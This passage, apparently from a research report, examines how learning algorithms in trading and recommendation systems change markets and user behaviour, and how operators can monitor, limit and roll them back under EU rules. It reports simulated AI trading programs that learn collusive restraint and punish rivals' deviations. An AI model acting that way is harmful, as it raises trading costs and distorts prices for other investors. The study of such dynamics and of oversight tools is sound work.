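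The result held in all 10,000 paired tests, but the effective sample is only the ten separately trained pairs. The simulated market had almost no random price movements, so repeated tests of one pair gave nearly the same answer. The researchers also examined only one deviation, the forced trade. Still, the punishment did not depend on a simple table, and it emerged after about 400,000 decisions per program, compared with at least 20 million for Dou and colleagues' programs.

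The punishing program's own costs hardly changed on average, although it could have earned more with nearby schedules that hurt its rival less. This is hard to explain as ordinary cost-cutting after a price change. Earlier in training, trades similar to the forced one had become more common and then rarer, as one would expect if the programs had learned from punishment to avoid them.

### Language models and fund runs

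Unlike a Q-learning table, which starts with no useful knowledge of the market, traders built on language models start with what they learned in training. In one simulated auction, such traders tended to sell assets that had gained value and keep those that had lost value, and they expected recent price movements to continue. The market developed bubbles much like those in experiments with people, and changing the traders' instructions made the bubbles considerably larger or smaller. In other experiments, older models produced fewer bubbles than people do, and newer reasoning models traded close to the asset's underlying value.

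These findings do not yet establish a general tendency. They also concern a different kind of behaviour from the learned punishment described above. If a model's parameters stay fixed, its behaviour comes from its training and instructions, and its own trading can change that behaviour only through the records it reads.

A fund run allows a more direct comparison between the two types of investor. Suppose 100 investors each have $1 in a fund whose assets will grow by 10%. Anyone who leaves early gets $1 back, but the fund has to sell $1.25 of assets in a hurry to pay it. If nobody leaves, everyone ends with $1.10. If 30 leave, the fund has $62.50 of assets left, which grow to $68.75, or 98 cents for each of the 70 who stayed. Each investor therefore does better by staying if the others stay and by leaving if enough others leave, so both a calm fund and a run can sustain themselves.

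The working paper *Ex Machina* uses a standard model of this problem. Its Q-learning investors coordinated well with each other but left early too often, which made the fund more fragile. Its language-model investors came closer to the predictions of economic theory, but they differed in their beliefs about what others would do, which weakened their coordination.

Withdrawing too early from a fund can be consistent with the caution of Q-learning traders, because leaving is often the safer choice in a run. The economist Hao Yang, commenting on the paper by Dou and colleagues, points to other simulations in which Q-learners prefer safe actions. In one, Q-learning speculators attack a weak currency less often than theory predicts, so they trigger fewer crises. If the same preference explains both results, learning programs could calm one market and destabilise another because the safe action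 differs between them.

### Collusion or incomplete learning

Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. Traders collude if they jointly earn more than they would in competition, and if each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. Many lawyers would object to the word "collusion" here, since the programs made no agreement and did not intend to cooperate.

That definition is broad enough to cover programs that have merely failed to discover that larger orders are more profitable. Koulouris and Campajola use a narrower one by the economist Joseph Harrington, which requires a pattern of rewarding cooperation and punishing departures from it. The quiet-market programs and the execution programs meet this test, at least for the deviations that the researchers tried. The noisy-market programs do not punish deviations, so calling their behaviour collusion makes it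 sound more organised than it is.

Goldstein replies that trading costs rise and prices become less informative whether or not the programs punish each other, so the effects on other investors are similar. This is a good reason for regulators to care about both cases. But the cause still matters, because better learning should remove an error but may not remove a strategy that works.

A related objection is that high profits in such simulations may come from too little exploration. Koulouris and Campajola cite research in which limited or rapidly declining exploration alone produced high profits. Dou and colleagues' experiments with different learning rates help distinguish between the explanations. The table shows scores when both programs use the same learning rate and the exploration schedule stays fixed.

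| Learning rate, α | Quiet market | Noisy market |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A low learning rate averages over more experience, so chance losses distort the estimates less. In the noisy market, where restraint came from such losses, a low rate nearly eliminated it and brought profits close to the competitive level. This supports the view that incomplete learning caused the higher profits. In the quiet market, where restraint depended on punishment, the lowest rate also reduced the score at first, because the programs stopped exploring before they could benefit from it. With longer exploration, better learning strengthened the restraint, and the score at a rate of 0.001 rose to about 0.8, the highest in that set of experiments.

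Koulouris and Campajola also checked whether their execution programs had missed the competitive solution because they explored too little. During training, each program tried trades on both sides of that solution at every step where it had a choice, and the pairs' costs repeatedly came close to the competitive level. This makes too little exploration a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

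### From simulations to real markets

Goldstein argues that these experiments are more credible guides to real markets than experiments on people, because a program cannot distinguish a laboratory from a real market. It therefore won't behave differently just because the experiment has ended. But the simulated markets may still not resemble real ones, since several of their features may be uncommon in practice.

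In the main experiments, every speculator uses the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues think this could happen in practice if firms buy systems from one supplier or build on similar models, much as online shops may use the same pricing software. In the quiet market, both programs still earned more than the competitive profit when they used different learning rates, between 0.001 and 0.1.

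Differences between programs matter much more in the noisy market. When a program with a learning rate of 0.001 competed against one with a rate of 0.1, it scored about 1.2, which is more than a member of a perfect cartel would earn, and its rival scored only 0.1. The weaker firm would have good reason to improve its program, but if both firms used the lower rate, each would score 0.2 and most of the extra profit would be gone.

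Dou and colleagues answer that programs may avoid such an arms race because it would leave everyone worse off. When the programs could also learn their own learning rates, they settled on high ones. But people choose these settings at most trading firms, and a firm that expects its rivals not to improve their algorithms has an incentive to improve its own first. Restraint that depends on learning errors therefore seems unlikely to last where firms compete on the quality of their algorithms.

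The experiments also do not cover every kind of opponent. In Banerjee and Szydlowski's model, rational investors predicted a Q-learner's trades and profited from them. In the simulations by Gufler and colleagues, five neural-network traders competed away most of their returns. In Dou and colleagues' quiet market, the score fell as the number of speculators grew from four to nine. A large market with many different traders is therefore much less favourable than a market with two similar ones.

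Training time is another difficulty. Sessions took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, which would mean centuries of live trading even at one period a minute. Yang asks whether firms would train for that long, and whether they have enough observations to do it.

Firms could train their programs in simulators instead, as Nasdaq did for its order type. But a program that learned against simulated rivals has no experience of the real ones, so its trades might not punish them effectively, and they might not change their behaviour in response. Dou and colleagues' speculators and Koulouris and Campajola's pairs learned together from the start, so each program had time to adapt to the other's reactions. Systems that two banks train separately would not have that history.

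Yang also notes that real market conditions are likely to vary, whereas the simulated market keeps the same rules and distribution of values. A real program might have to relearn before any restraint could develop. The execution programs needed far fewer decisions, which weakens the objection about the length of training. But they trained in much simpler conditions than a live trader faces, with one task, one rival and almost no noise.

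Researchers could settle much of this if they knew which firms used which algorithms, but Goldstein says that no such data are available. Collusion between programs could raise trading costs and make prices less informative, but so could a loss of traders or an increase in risk. An outsider cannot tell which is the cause without knowing which algorithms are learning and from what.

The closest field evidence comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2023) studied these stations after pricing software became widely available. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Among adopting stations, profit margins rose only at those with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted, and the increase took about a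 year to appear.

This fits the idea that pricing programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. An ordinary improvement in pricing should also have helped stations without competitors, and its effect should not have depended on what the neighbour used. But the researchers could not inspect the software, so they could not tell whether it learned by trial and error or followed pre-written rules, such as matching a rival's price increase.

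Petrol stations can also notice and answer a rival's move unusually easily. They post their prices in public, they face the same few neighbours every day, and a new competitor has to build a station. Traders on a stock exchange usually cannot see who sent an order, new rivals can arrive within seconds, and much of the price movement is unrelated to any one trader. The study therefore supports the possibility that algorithms learn restraint where rivals can watch each other closely. It does not estimate how often trading programs can do so, or test whether chance losses make them cautious when they cannot.

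## Why the changes are hard to foresee

The petrol stations' margins took about a year to rise, so an owner who tried the pricing software for a month would probably have missed the increase. Delay is one reason people fail to foresee what a learning system will do. Chance events can also decide the outcome, and tiny differences can grow into large ones. A trial can fail to measure the effect of a full launch, and a simulator can leave out how people react. Extra data or computing power would help much more with some of these problems than with others.

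### Chance in the first few clicks

Suppose a feed has two new clips, C and D, that viewers like equally, and it shows each in proportion to its past clicks. Each starts with one click, so the next click is equally likely to go to either. If C gets it, C has two of the three clicks and a two-thirds chance of getting the one after. C therefore has a 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 chance of getting both new clicks. D has the same chance, which leaves a 1/3 chance that they get one each. Likewise, after 100 new clicks, every split from 100–0 to 0–100 is equally likely.

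C's share of the clicks eventually settles, but the final share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Each of the two equally good clips has a 20% chance of ending up with more than 80% of the clicks, so there is a 40% chance that one of them does. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn.

Nobody can predict the winner at launch, however much they know about the clips and the viewers, because the events that decide it have not happened yet. But anyone who knows the rule can calculate the spread of outcomes exactly, and the winner becomes clear early. If C leads by 8 clicks to 4 after the first ten new clicks, it has an 89% chance of finishing ahead.

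The operator can narrow the spread by showing the clips equally often until each has ten clicks, and only then letting past clicks affect how often each is shown. C's final share then has a standard deviation of about 0.11, and in 95% of launches it ends between 29% and 71%. The chance that either clip ends above 80% falls from 40% to about 0.3%.

If one clip is better, it eventually wins under this rule, but that can take a long time. Suppose viewers click on one clip 12% of the time and on the other 10%, and each again starts with one click. The worse clip still leads in about 23% of launches after 1,000 clicks, and in about 7% after a million. Even if the operator knew both click rates exactly, they couldn't predict which launches those would be. This matters more to the person who made the clip than to the platform, which can forecast quite closely how many of its thousands of launches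 will turn out lopsided.

### Chaos when several programs learn

With C and D, every click involves chance. A chaotic system can be unpredictable even without chance. If two copies of it follow the same fixed rules from almost the same starting point, the gap between them grows exponentially until one can't be used to predict the other.

In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) found that two simulated players learning rock–paper–scissors can behave chaotically. Each player gradually plays a move more often if it does better than that player's average, and less often if it does worse. When a tie pays nothing, the players' habits move in regular patterns. The researchers then changed the payoffs so that a tie earned one player half a point and cost the other half a point. They started the first player at 50% rock and varied how the rest was divided between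 paper and scissors. The habits moved chaotically when paper started at 1%, 2%, 3% or 4%, but regularly when it started at 5%. They conclude that nobody can tell in advance which kind of motion an arbitrary starting point will produce.

The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast a small gap grows on average. In the most chaotic of these cases it was 0.0616, so the gap doubles about every 11 units of the model's time. An error of one millionth in measuring the players' habits would take about 187 units to grow to a tenth. Measuring a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only another 112 units, and each further extension of that length would require another thousandfold improvement.

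Even here, each player's average score over a long period is predictable. It is the same as if both players had chosen their moves at random with equal probability. This does not hold for chaos in general. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes learners with similar interests who keep failing to coordinate and get worse average results than they would in equilibrium.

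A trader has thousands of possible moves, far more than the three in rock–paper–scissors. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) gave two players 50 moves each and drew the payoffs at random. Each player came to favour moves that would have done well against the other's recent play, giving older results gradually less weight. The players' strategies tended to settle when memory was short and one player's gain was the other's loss, and to become chaotic when memory was long and the two players' payoffs were unrelated. In the chaotic cases, payoffs changed little for long periods and then fluctuated in bursts, much as prices do in financial markets.

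Galla and Farmer concluded that some of this chaos involved so many independent directions of movement that no reasonable amount of past data would allow a forecast. However, they could roughly calculate the boundary between settling and chaos from the players' memory, how strongly the players favour successful moves, and how opposed their interests are. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) extended the analysis and found that the range of settings in which learning settles shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows.

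Prediction models that affect what they predict can behave in the same way. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, suppose that several firms forecast the same quantity, such as a price, and that their combined forecasts push it in the opposite direction. Each firm's forecast is a weighted average of two inputs, and each round the firm shifts weight towards the input that would have reduced its error. If all the firms start alike, a single number p, the weight on the first input, describes them all. In the paper's numerical example it changes as follows:

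new p = p / (p + (1 − p)e^(20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7)))

Here η (eta) is the learning rate and L is the firms' combined influence. When L is 14, the outcome falls by 14 whenever the shared forecast rises by one. The weight stops changing if it reaches 0.7. The table applies the formula with L = 14, first from two nearly identical starting points at a learning rate of 0.05, then at 0.01.

| Round | η = 0.05, start 0.200 | η = 0.05, start 0.201 | η = 0.01, start 0.200 |
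|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 15 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| 19 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 21 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

At the higher learning rate, the two paths stay close for ten rounds but no longer resemble each other by the twenty-first. At the lower rate, the weight settles within five rounds. When the weight is near 0.7, each round multiplies its distance from 0.7 by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L), where η is the learning rate and L is the influence. The weight can therefore settle there only if η(1 + L) is below about 0.48, which limits L to about 8.5 at a learning rate of 0.05 and 1.4 at a rate of 0.2.

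Piliouras and Yu prove that, in a market of this type, any fixed learning rate leads to chaos once the combined influence is large enough. They describe this as a danger of more firms entering the market. But the proof depends on the combined influence, so dividing the same capital among more firms would not cause chaos.

None of these works demonstrates chaos in a deployed recommender or trading system. The learners in them also never stop adjusting, whereas Dou and colleagues' simulated Q-learning traders explored less and less until their policies stopped changing. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that chaos is possible even with two players and two moves each, and that random noise does not rule it out. But it acknowledges that real players would probably change how they learned as the game went on, and it leaves open whether such chaos matters outside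 the model. Chaos has not yet been established as the explanation for anything a commercial system has done, but the possibility is a reason to check learning rates and influence before a launch.

### Trials that share data

Companies usually try a new recommender in an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares the results. The comparison is fair if one group's version does not affect the other group. But when both versions retrain on the same log, each learns partly from the other's choices, so neither behaves as it would alone.

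In the earlier example, 10% of viewers click on video A and 12% click on video B. One version of the feed always shows whichever video is ahead so far. When it runs alone, it gets stuck on A nearly three times in ten, so it averages about 1,140 clicks per 10,000 showings. A second version gives 5% of showings to the video that is behind, which is enough to identify B as the better one, and then gets 1,190 clicks. In a test where both versions learn from a shared log, the first version uses the second's data on B. It then shows only B and gets 1,200 clicks, while the second still gets 1,190. The test therefore favours the first version, even though it would do worse after a full launch, when it would no longer have the second version's data.

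*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that such reversals are not limited to one example. An algorithm that never explores will normally keep losing clicks for as long as it runs, but its total loss stays bounded when it shares data with a standard exploring method. The test still picks the better version when the other is worse because it explores too much. Li and colleagues suggest moving more users to the apparent winner in stages. If overall results get worse as its share grows, the test has probably picked the wrong version.

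An A/B test of two recommenders can be distorted when each learns from the other's data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They simulated 100 users and 1,000 items, and tested four recommenders in pairs. In the worst cases, an ordinary A/B test overstated by nearly a factor of ten how often users would take up a recommender's suggestions. The distortion was often one-sided, because one recommender benefited more from the other's data than vice versa.

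The paper also has field evidence from a large recommender used by millions of people. The operator promoted recently published content in randomly chosen countries. Users in the other countries also watched or read more of this content, even though the recommender there was unchanged. The increase was larger where tastes overlapped more with those in the chosen countries. One would expect this pattern if the shared system learned which new items were good from the chosen countries' data. Brennan and colleagues caution that this correlation does not fully establish the cause.

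More users would not remove the bias. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) simulated a platform that ranks short and long videos by a weighted sum of the predicted chance that a viewer finishes the video and the predicted time spent on it. The test compared a weight of 10 on finishing with a weight of 9. Each simulated test had 1.28 million users, and Si ran it 100 times for each of four ways of training the models. The table shows errors in the estimated effect on viewing time, in the simulation's own units. False alarms are tests that reported a difference between two identical versions, which should happen in about 5% of such comparisons.

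| Training during the test | Average error | Typical scatter | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions use all data | −0.059 | 0.009 | 7% |
| No retraining | −0.047 | 0.008 | 6% |
| Each version uses only its own data | 0.008 | 0.042 | 65% |
| All data, weighted | −0.005 | 0.012 | 9% |

With a shared log, the average error is more than six times the scatter between repeated tests. A larger test would reduce the scatter but not the average error, so the results would be more consistent but still wrong. Freezing both models helps only a little, because the test then leaves out the effect of retraining.

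Separate logs nearly remove the average error, but two identical versions that train on different users drift apart by chance. The usual statistical test allows for differences between users but not between models. On another measure, the share of short videos, the test gave a false alarm 94% of the time. More data would help, because each model would have enough to learn reliably. The weighted method estimates how likely each example is to have come from each version and weights it accordingly. This method did best on viewing time but still gave false alarms 45% of the time on the share of short videos.

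*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on a live advertising system. The researchers' company, Dable, runs software that bids for advertising space just before an advert appears. The software learns only from auctions it wins, so when versions share a log, much of its content depends on a rival version's bids and choice of adverts. The researchers first ran one model alone for two days and kept a copy trained only on its own data. They then ran this copy beside four others that had trained on different selections of a mixed log.

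The clean copy paid 19.58 per click in local currency, and the copy trained on the full shared log paid 9.73. A manager who saw only the second figure would have expected clicks at half the price the clean copy paid. The final comparison covered one advertiser for three days, and the margins of error overlap (13 to 32 for the first figure and 6 to 20 for the second). The live test therefore suggests that the distortion can be large, but it does not provide a good estimate of its size.

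### Effects that arrive late

A trial can also mislead because it is small or short. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes a new thumbnail format that the games platform Roblox introduced to two groups of users in turn. The A/B test before each launch showed no significant effect, but analysis afterwards showed an improvement. Changes to the ranking formula similarly produced small gains in testing and larger ones after launch.

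Zheng and Zhao suggest that the gains came from creators redesigning their thumbnails once the new format was widespread, and from the recommender then learning from the extra attention those thumbnails drew. Neither could happen while only a few users saw the format. The paper gives no figures for the gains, and a comparison after launch no longer has a randomly chosen control group, so something else may have contributed.

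Changes in who uses a service take longer still. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows mathematically that a short test can give contradictory signals about a better recommender, because the mix of users has not yet changed. Suppose a video service gains 100 keen and 100 casual users a month. Keen users watch for 60 minutes a day, and 5% of them leave each month. Casual users watch for 10 minutes a day, and 20% of them leave each month. The service settles at 2,000 keen and 500 casual users, with an average of 50 minutes a day across all users.

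A new ranker now halves the rate at which casual users leave, to 10%, and changes nothing else. The number of casual users will gradually double to 1,000. Total viewing will rise by 4%, but average viewing per user will fall by 13%, to about 43 minutes. After two months, only about a fifth of the increase in casual users has happened, and average viewing has already slipped to 48.5 minutes. A manager would reject the ranker if judging it by minutes per user, but keep it if judging it by departures.

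Even a six-month test, as long as the longest feed experiment described earlier, would capture just under half of the change in this example. A larger sample would not capture more of it, but could measure the new departure rate precisely within the first month. If the number of new users stays steady, an operator can calculate the full change from that rate. Operators can therefore use a short test to forecast a slow effect when they know the mechanism. Nobody could have forecast the Roblox creators' redesigns this way, because the creators had not yet responded.

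### Simulated users and traders

Simulators avoid the wait, and a company can run them thousands of times without annoying a customer or losing money. But someone has to decide how the simulated people react, and recorded data often cannot settle that. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) notes that public logs usually contain the outcomes of only one past way of assigning users. Its simulations therefore take people's ordinary behaviour from real data and add assumptions about how users affect one another.

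Suppose a feed has gone a year without retraining. It has predicted 10 seconds of watch time for every clip, and viewers have watched for 15 seconds on average. In one simulator, the average watch time is 10 + 0.5θ seconds, where θ is the prediction, and in another it is 3 + 1.2θ. Both give 15 when θ is 10, so both match the log. But if the operator starts retraining, predictions settle at 20 seconds in the first simulator and grow without limit in the second.

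Setting the prediction to 15 for a single day would probably help the operator choose between the two simulators, because viewers would watch for 17.5 seconds if the first is right and 21 if the second is. A second year of the same log would not help, and neither would a faster computer. The operator needs more varied data, and getting it means changing the feed that real people see.

Trading simulators have the same gap, since the other side of the market often does not react at all, as with replayed order books. Oh and colleagues tested their methods in a simulator before the live trial, replacing rival bidders with a formula that set a price for each auction. In the simulator, training each model only on its own log removed nearly 90% of the distortion that the shared log had caused, but in the live trial it closed only about 10% of the gap in cost per click.

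The simulator was also a poor guide to what caused the distortion. In the simulator, the models usually differed in which advert they chose and rarely in how much they bid, so leaving out examples with conflicting bids made almost no difference. In the live system, leaving them out brought the cost per click to 20.02, the closest match to the clean copy's 19.58. The two tests measured distortion in different ways and the live results are noisy, so the contrast is only suggestive. But the simulator had no rivals who could respond to a bid, so its designers could not have used it to learn what real rivals would do.

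### What operators can forecast

The direction of a change is often easier to forecast than its size. Brennan and colleagues expected the promotion of recent content to spill over into countries with similar tastes, and it did. In Banerjee and Szydlowski's model, a trader that learns faster makes prices more volatile, whatever the exact numbers. But forecasting the direction still depends on knowing the main mechanism. The Chinese video platform's bedtime reminders were supposed to reduce late-night viewing but increased it.

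Operators can also forecast ranges of outcomes, and computing power helps them do this. Running a simulated market many times, as Dou and colleagues did, gives a good idea of how profits vary between runs, even though nobody could predict how a particular run would end. Such a range is only as accurate as the simulator, but some ranges can be forecast without one. For example, in normal conditions, retraining cannot move the waits in Nasdaq's order system outside the limits the exchange has fixed.

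Stability thresholds allow a third kind of forecast. An engineer who knows the learning rate and the strength of the feedback can work out whether small disturbances will die out, without forecasting the path that follows each one. The engineer can look up the learning rate, which is a setting, but has to measure the strength of the feedback again whenever a trading firm adds capital or its rivals leave.

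Short forecasts can be accurate even in a chaotic system. In the example from Piliouras and Yu, an error of 0.001 in the starting weight grew to only about 0.013 in ten rounds. Measuring the weight every few rounds would help an operator of such a system more than measuring it very precisely, because each new measurement would usually allow a good forecast of the next few rounds.

Firms keep their trading algorithms secret, so outsiders, including rivals, cannot calculate what the algorithms will learn. Disclosure would help, but perhaps not for long. Sato and colleagues point out that if a player learns in a regular way, an opponent who can extrapolate will exploit the pattern. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either in equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy, or in chaos, where neither can forecast the other. If they are right, a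 firm that buys more computing power may predict its rivals better for a while, but once the rivals have bought it too, none of them will be able to exploit any pattern that remains.

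## Detecting and limiting the changes

Operators can monitor what a system does even when they can't predict what it will learn. They usually check its accuracy, which is how closely its predictions match users' later behavior or later prices. Accuracy is easy to measure from the log, but it can stay just as high while a feed changes almost completely.

### A feed that drifts without losing accuracy

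Suppose a feed offers two kinds of clip, cookery and true crime. When it predicts equal click rates, it shows both equally often. For each percentage point by which one kind's predicted rate exceeds the other's, that kind gets ten percentage points more of the feed. At launch, users click on 12% of cookery clips and 10% of true crime clips, so true crime gets 30% of showings.

People come to like crime clips more as they watch them. If crime stayed at 30% of the feed, its click rate would rise to 10.5% and stop there. But the operator refits the model every night, and the refitted model shows more crime, which raises the click rate further. Each month the click rate rises by half a percentage point and crime's share of the feed rises by five points. After ten months, users click on 15% of crime clips, and crime fills 80% of the feed.

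The click rate moves by less than 0.02 points a day, so the nightly predictions are never off by more than that. A chart of accuracy would stay flat for ten months while clicks per 100 showings rose from 11.4 to 14.4, which most managers would count as a success.

A hit television series could have produced the same log by making everyone more interested in true crime, and the feed would only have followed that interest. The table compares the two explanations and includes two extra measurements, one from a frozen copy of the launch model and one from a group of users whom the operator kept on the launch model.

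| After ten months | The feed changed tastes | A television series changed tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest daily prediction error | 0.02 points | 0.02 points |
| Crime's share of the live feed | 80% | 80% |
| Share the frozen copy would choose | 30% | 30% |
| Click rate on crime, ordinary users | 15% | 15% |
| Click rate on crime, users kept on the launch model | 10.5% | 15% |

### Reference copies and holdout groups

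The operator runs a frozen reference copy beside the live model on the same requests and records its choices without showing them to anyone. In the example, its choices differ from the live feed's by 5 percentage points after one month and by 50 after ten. New uploads or new users cannot explain the gap, since both models receive the same requests and differ only in their parameters.

The frozen copy therefore shows the drift, but not whether the feed or the television series caused it. It is also inaccurate, because it still predicts 10% for clips that now draw 15%. A manager who compared the two models on accuracy alone would conclude that retraining was working well.

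If the models use viewing histories as input, comparing the live model with a frozen copy can miss part of the change. Months of crime clips would fill those histories, and both models would respond to them in the same way. To find the missed part, the operator can run one model twice for the same users, once with their histories from launch day and once with their current ones.

In trading, a reference copy is reliable for only one decision at a time. If the copy would have bought 1,000 shares when the live program bought 5,000, the two should then hold different amounts and face different prices, but the copy receives only the prices that followed the live program's order. Its cumulative profit is then as doubtful as any result from a replayed order book.

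A holdout group consists of randomly chosen users who stay on an older policy. Comparing them with ordinary users helps distinguish between the two explanations in the example, because a television series would reach both groups. The holdout group can be small. If individual click rates on crime have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, 1,000 users are enough to measure the average to within about 0.3 points. After three months, the average would be 11.5% for ordinary users and at most 10.5% for the holdout group, a difference that would be easy to detect with a group of that size.

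The operator can also refit a second copy each night on the holdout's log alone, again without showing its choices. This copy keeps up to date with the news and new series but learns nothing from the live feed's selections. It would give crime 35% of the feed if the feed had changed tastes, and 80% if the television series had. Comparing it with the live model comes close to measuring how much of the drift is due to the live system's own experience. Both models should train on equal amounts of data, and the operator should run several copies of each, since identical models with separate logs can drift apart by chance, as Si found in simulations of A/B tests.

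Holdouts also have limits. If creators notice that crime does well and stop making cookery clips, the holdout users get fewer good cookery clips too, so the comparison understates the feed's effect. After a year, the launch model may also handle new kinds of clip so badly that the operator has to replace it, which ends the long comparison.

Trading firms have no exact equivalent of a holdout. A firm can run last year's program on a small account, but that account trades at prices moved by the large account running the current program.

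### Statistical tests and approvals

Operators can also test whether the distribution of inputs or actions has shifted. For a feed, the actions are the kinds of clip it shows. For a trading program, they include order sizes, cancellations and the time it holds a position. One common measure, which lenders use to watch their credit scores, is the population stability index:

PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

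The sum runs over all categories, and by a common rule of thumb a value above 0.25 means a major change. In the example, crime's share rose from 30% at launch to 80% ten months later, while cookery's fell from 70% to 20%, which gives an index of 1.12. The index passes 0.25 after five months if each month is compared with launch, but it never exceeds 0.015 if each month is compared with the one before, so a test whose baseline moves along with the system can miss a large change made in small steps.

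The test cannot identify the cause either, and it can easily raise false alarms. An operator who tests 200 unrelated measures each day, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, should expect ten alarms a day when nothing has changed. With millions of records, even a trivial shift is statistically significant, so it makes more sense to decide in advance how large a shift would matter.

Scheduled retraining with human approval has the same weakness as the moving baseline. Suppose the feed's operator releases a new model once a month, and a manager compares each one with its predecessor. Every version fits the latest data better and changes the feed by only five points. A careful manager could approve ten such versions in a row. Nasdaq's rule for its order type allows the release of a retrained version only if it does better on two fixed goals. That rule would block a worse model, but not one that reaches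 the same goals in an unexpected way. Comparing each candidate with the launch version as well as with its predecessor would expose the accumulated change.

Retraining less often gives people more time to notice the problem, but it doesn't make an unstable loop stable. In the watch-time example with ε = 1.2, the fifth retraining brings the prediction to 74 seconds whether the five retrainings take a week or five months.

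### Limits on exposure and positions

An operator can limit a change without understanding its cause. If the operator had capped every topic at half of the feed, crime's share would have stopped growing after four months. But the cap would also have applied when tastes changed for other reasons, so it would have withheld crime clips from people who had become keen on them because of the television series.

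Limits on a trader's holdings contain the damage, but they can leave the faulty learning in place. In the earlier example, the toy trading program with the larger sum of money reacted to a single piece of news with estimates that swung more widely each time. If the firm caps the program's holding at the level corresponding to an estimate of 30 basis points, the swings stop growing but never die out. The program goes from its largest permitted bet on a rise to its largest permitted bet on a fall and back about every 14 periods. Each swing moves the price by 330 basis points, although the original news was worth only 100.

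Risk managers learn more from how often a program reaches its limit than from whether it ever exceeds that limit. In this case, the program would never exceed its limit but would reach it every seven periods, on alternate sides.

### Rollback and kill switches

Rollback restores an earlier version of the model. It is quick if the operator has kept the old parameters, and it is the right response to a corrupted file or a bad batch of data. It does much less to undo changes the model has made in the world.

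If the operator of the crime-filled feed restores the launch model after ten months, the feed returns to 30% crime for only one day. Users still click on 15% of the crime clips they see, so the first nightly refit puts crime back at 80%. Turning off retraining would keep the share at 30% and give users' tastes a chance to fade, though they might not. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching off X's algorithm had no effect comparable to switching it on.

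Rolling back a trading program can move the market. Four periods after the news, the toy program without a cap has an estimate of 54 basis points and a correspondingly large holding. If the firm restores the version from before the news, whose estimate was zero, the restored program sells everything. This pushes the price down by about 295 basis points, nearly three times the size of the original news. The program then learns from that fall, and its next estimate is −59 basis points. The firm also cannot reverse the trades it has already made or erase what rivals learned from them.

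A kill switch avoids the forced sale because it stops the program and cancels its open orders. The firm keeps the holding, and a person has to decide what to do with it, probably in a hurry. If the program was halfway through buying shares for a pension fund, the fund still needs the rest. Stopping a feed's recommendation algorithm means showing something else, such as posts from followed accounts in chronological order, so the operator has to keep that alternative working.

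Some proposals would put the switch outside the firm. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, a Bank of England staff blog, suggests that withdrawing access to payment networks could stop an AI agent from acting at any meaningful scale. Brunnermeier's *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026) argues that AI agents may learn how people respond while people cannot reliably anticipate the agents, and recommends dividing up markets so that a human fallback survives. A switch would need a fallback of this kind so that people could still trade after the programs stop.

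### Duties under EU law

The EU's main rules for trading algorithms, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, have required investment firms to use several of these safeguards since January 2018. The United Kingdom kept a version of the rules when it left the EU.

- Article 5 requires testing before a firm deploys an algorithm or substantially updates it. A person designated by senior management must authorise the release, and the firm must record who made and approved each material change to the software.
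- Article 8 requires the firm to set limits before deployment, including limits on orders and positions.
- Article 9 requires a yearly self-assessment and validation of the firm's algorithms, strategies and governance. Risk managers write the report, and senior management approves it.
- Article 10 adds stress tests at twice the highest volume of messages and trades in the previous six months.
- Article 12 requires a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders.
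- Article 16 requires real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds of the event.

These duties suit software that changes in distinct releases. The regulation doesn't specify how much a model's weights must change before an update counts as substantial. One night's refit is probably minor, but 200 of them may add up to a different program without the firm ever clearly having to test again. The yearly validation should in principle cover the accumulated change, but it would do so reliably only if the firm compared the current model with last year's on the same inputs, which the regulation does not expressly require. The kill function, as the regulation defines it, applies to orders but not holdings.

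For recommenders, the closest equivalent is the Digital Services Act, whose strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the systemic risks from their services, including risks to elections, minors and users' mental well-being. The assessment must consider the design of the recommender. Under Article 35 the platforms must reduce the risks they find, such as by testing and adapting the recommender, and Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit.

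A platform must also repeat the assessment before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A feed can drift without the platform introducing a new feature, so the extra assessment may never take place. The yearly assessment could still detect the drift if the platform has a holdout group or old model versions to compare with, but the Act does not specifically require either. Under Article 38, these platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. That version could also serve as a fallback when an operator has to switch off the personalised feed.

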